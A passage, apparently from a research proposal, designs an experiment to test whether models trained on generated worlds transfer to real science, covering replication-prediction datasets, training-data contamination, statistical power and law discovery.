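The third copy is necessary because almost any further reinforcement learning may teach a model to finish its answers, and finishing answers was the main benefit in Lorup's broader test. The researchers could reduce this effect by first teaching all three copies the answer format. They should also report accuracy separately for the tasks that all three answered.

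The test would use scientific datasets that none of the copies has seen, with questions that scientists settled only later. A model might receive the data from an original study and estimate the probability that the study's claim will replicate. The answers could come from replications like those in *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which uses claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams retested against preregistered criteria for success. Twenty of the replications are observational and 19 are experimental. Replication results are less certain than a generator's hidden rule, because a real but small effect can fail to replicate by chance.

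A model may also have read how an old replication turned out. Researchers could use only results published after the model's training data ends, as *SciGame* does. It would be safer to collect the models' answers while the replications are still in progress.

Thirty-nine claims would be too few to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points in accuracy between two copies. Suppose the better copy alone is right on 20% of claims and the other alone is right on 10%. With 39 claims, that is about 8 against 4, and two equally good copies would produce a split at least that uneven 39% of the time. The researchers would need about 230 claims for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need several training runs for each copy and a stopping point fixed in advance, since Lorup's workflow score changed by 0.13 between two versions from the same run.

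A replication tests a single claim, so the experiment should also have the models try to discover laws. They could propose a formula from the measurements available at some past date. The researchers would then compare the formula with later, more precise measurements and with the law the field eventually adopted.

The test could also examine the main argument against transfer. In half of the tasks, the instructions would list the relevant variables, as a generated world does. In the other half, the model would get the raw records, including the faulty ones, and have to choose the variables itself. If the copy trained on generated worlds did better than the third copy only in the first half, it would have learned to test explanations but not to choose the variables for them.
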